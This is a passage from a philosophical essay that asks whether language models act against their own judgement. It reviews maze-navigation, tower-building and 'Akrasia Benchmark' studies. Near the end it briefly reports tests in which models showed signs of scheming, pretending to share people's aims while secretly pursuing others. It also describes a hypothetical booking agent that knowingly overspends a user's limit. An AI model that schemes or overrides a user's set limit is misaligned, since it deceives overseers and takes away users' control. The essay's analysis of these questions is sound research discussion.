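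These failures have different explanations. If the woman knows that the surgery stops taking calls at six and that it is five to six, but hasn't put the two together, she has overlooked something rather than knowingly failed. A model distracted by an irrelevant cue is more like Michael Smith's diner, who is so absorbed in his food that his desire for health doesn't combine with what he knows. A model that chooses the wrong sub-goal may have misjudged the means or may be pursuing something else. So a large knowing-doing gap isn't enough to show that a model fails knowingly.

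Some researchers use the term for errors of execution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, applies it to a model that can write out the correct algorithm for a problem but can't carry it out correctly, and recommends having an external interpreter run the algorithm. A boy who can explain long division but gets the answer wrong has made a mistake, and the same may be true of a model that writes a correct program but makes errors when running it without an interpreter.

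But an interpreter takes over the choice as well as the arithmetic, so its success would not show that execution was the problem. A program that followed the upper-confidence-bound rule would have pressed the untried button, whatever the reason Gemma didn't. Similarly, if the woman's husband had rung the dentist, she would have had her appointment, but we still wouldn't know why she hadn't rung herself.

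### Belief and action in a maze

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure beliefs and values separately. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a nine-by-nine maze, where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. They compared its moves when it had to answer at once with its moves after reasoning, and split expected regret into the belief-action gap and the value of knowing the true state.

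| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by more than 40 per cent after reasoning, although the beliefs that the researchers decoded from the model's activations became less precise. In states absent from the probe's training data, the probe identified the model's exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The researchers infer that reasoning can bring a model's actions into line with its beliefs and values without making its beliefs about its location more precise.

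This may be right, but the gap can also shrink just because the probes read the agent's beliefs less precisely. When the booking agent was 80 per cent confident in the phone line but filled in the web form, the gap was 0.6 and the value of perfect information was 0.2. If a less precise probe had put its confidence at 60 per cent, the gap would have been 0.2 and the value of perfect information 0.4, even though the agent had done the same thing. The value of information rises here by half as much as the gap falls, as it did in the maze. The gap fell by a similar amount on the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right both times, but the decoded beliefs became more spread out on those decisions too.

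Another doubt is that the estimated values may not be the model's actual values. Okcu and colleagues fitted them separately for the two conditions. In the condition before reasoning, the estimates predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's moves in states held back for testing, and guessing at random among the four possible moves would predict 25 per cent. A gap of 0.467 relative to such a poor estimate of the model's values isn't strong evidence that it acted against its values.

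Three decisions come closer to a knowing failure. They were among 13 that the researchers selected for further study, and in each one the model walked into a wall. In all three cases, when the researchers asked the model in separate runs whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. Walking into a wall serves no sensible end in the maze, so the model was probably not pursuing a different end. But three selected cases are very few, and the question may have drawn the model's attention to a square it had ignored when it moved. Similarly, if someone asks the woman at ten past six when the surgery closes, she may answer correctly and only then realise that she had lost track of the time.

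Okcu and colleagues also found 161 points at which the model's preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one while it was reasoning. In 66 of these cases, it still correctly answered six questions about its current state. Those questions covered only the neighbouring walls, the key and the door, so a model can answer them all correctly and still be wrong about which route is shorter. In that case, its bad move is a mistake about means.

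In an earlier maze study, Arghal and colleagues found that such mistakes are common. They used a probe to reconstruct the same model's map of the maze from its activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, so more than half of the model's errors may have been sensible given where it took itself and the goal to be. This figure may be too high, because in an open maze two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves will be right on an imprecise map by chance. In the mazes with the most walls, the figure was 37.4 per cent.

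The same study gives some evidence that the model had an end other than reaching the goal. When the maze had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without the key. The difference is small, but attraction to such objects could explain some of the model's failures. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions didn't fully suppress this association.

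### Chance and written reasoning

Since gpt-oss-20b chose its words partly at random, a bad move in the maze might be an unlucky draw. For 1,276 decisions, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate move. At the last point they checked, the move it favoured was always the one it went on to make, so the final draw explains few if any of its bad moves. Chance may still have affected the earlier reasoning, since the model's preference changed six times on average before it settled. Running each decision many times would help to show whether it did, because chance would be a poor explanation for a bad move that the model made nearly every time.

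Another possibility is that the written reasoning has little to do with the action. If so, a model could write down the right answer and act on something else, and we would be wrong to say that it had acted against its judgement. Okcu and colleagues tested this by combining the maze from one decision with the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model assigned a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. They also added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This changed its preferred move every time when it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would eventually make, and 62.5 per cent of the time even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in fewer than a tenth of cases.

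The text influences the action, but the part that announces a decision often comes after the decision. The model's preference typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice in writing, its preference almost always settled before the statement, typically by 523 tokens (a few hundred words). Korsgaard thinks an addict often finds his excuse after he has lost control, and a model's stated conclusion may be like that excuse. For example, Gemma may have written that green had the highest score because it was already going to press green.

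The borrowed reasoning also casts doubt on whether the model has an end at all. Someone who wanted to reach the goal should ignore notes that describe a different position in the maze. A model that follows them seems to be continuing a text, largely regardless of its position. However, Okcu and colleagues asked for a move immediately, so they didn't test whether the model would have noticed the mismatch if it had kept reasoning.

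Changing the activations had much less effect than changing the text. The researchers took a set of activations that predicted how decided the model was and shifted them in a direction associated with a particular move. The model switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than after a random shift of the same size. Other edits might have worked, so the researchers don't conclude that the model does not use this information. They also say that their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

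### Effort towards an assigned goal

A model might also do badly because it isn't trying very hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* separates this from a lack of ability with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 centimetres on average, and making full use of its measuring skill should give 18. If the model actually gets 16.5, its score is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

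The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. The models had to arrange up to five blocks into towers, and in some tasks they first had to find out how tall the blocks were. Each measurement was unreliable, so the models needed several per block. They measured a block repeatedly when that was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step in building something, and most then built a worse tower than they could have. The longer text of the larger task didn't explain the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

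One response from Gemini 1.5 Pro resembles weakness of will more than anything in the other experiments does. The model measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, added "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor tower. Nothing prevented it from measuring again. But it may not have been instrumentally incoherent, because it wrote only that more measurements would be better and may have treated one per block as enough.

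The model may also never have had the goal of building the best possible tower. The researchers point out that they tested only the goal in the instructions, and that companies may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model with those aims would have reason to stop measuring early. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", though still well short of what its abilities allowed, and it did worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. This suggests that part of the problem was how much the model cared about the goal, or something like caring, although the model may also have taken the encouragement as a sign that the user wanted precision.

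One could test the brevity explanation by letting the model take ten measurements with one short command. If it used the command and built good towers, it had probably been saving words. If it still took one measurement at a time while writing that it should take more, it would be less convincing to say that it was pursuing a different end. The study would also need repeating on newer models. The researchers tried some reasoning models, but those often invented the results of their own actions, which made them hard to test.

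### Changed answers

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, explicitly applies the idea of akrasia to language models. The Akrasia Benchmark puts the same question to a model under four conditions:

- baseline: the plain question, such as what the capital of France is;
- synonym: the same question in different words;
- temporal: the question again, after about 250 tokens of unrelated text;
- temptation: the question with some pressure towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that many people say London, a misleading multiple-choice option, or the wording "It's not Paris, is it?"

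A model slips if it answers the plain question correctly and gets any of the other versions wrong. Yang used 132 questions about facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and reports detailed results for three small models. After rewording or delay, the models repeated at least 98 per cent of their correct answers. Under temptation, Qwen2.5 7B repeated 96 or 97 per cent, GPT-4o-mini 94 to 96 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B only 83 to 88 per cent. Remarks about what many people say almost never made Llama slip. It did worst on negative questions, where it repeated as few as 70 per cent of its correct answers. Some slips occurred even when a model always produced its most probable word, so random sampling doesn't explain them all.

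These slips are inconsistencies, but probably not akrasia. Someone who says Paris, hears that many people say London, and then says London may have changed his mind, which Holton would call judgement shift. A model that gets "It's not Paris, is it?" wrong may also have misread a confusing question. To be akratic, a model would have to say London while still judging that Paris is the right answer. Yang describes the slips as involuntary errors, whereas an akratic person acts intentionally. A better test would ask the model, straight after a slip, which answer it thinks is true. Yang calls the benchmark preliminary and far too simple, but it does at least separate the effects of pressure from those of rewording and delay.

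Yang also asked eleven models whether scheming was, all things considered, the best course of action. All of them said it wasn't, at least as a rule. In earlier tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, several of them had shown signs of scheming, which meant pretending to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. Yang takes this contrast as strong evidence of akrasia. But a general opinion about scheming isn't a judgement about a particular case, and some of the models allowed for exceptions, such as protecting people from harm. A model that was scheming would also have good reason to say it disapproved.

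A model also doesn't fail by its own standard merely because it knowingly breaks a user's rule. Suppose the woman tells her booking agent to spend no more than £200, but the only appointment left costs £300. The agent notes the limit and books anyway. It has disobeyed her, and she may be right to stop using it. But if its end was to save the tooth, it took the necessary means. It would be instrumentally incoherent if it intended to stay within the limit, believed it could do so only by deciding now to turn down the appointment, and did not decide to.
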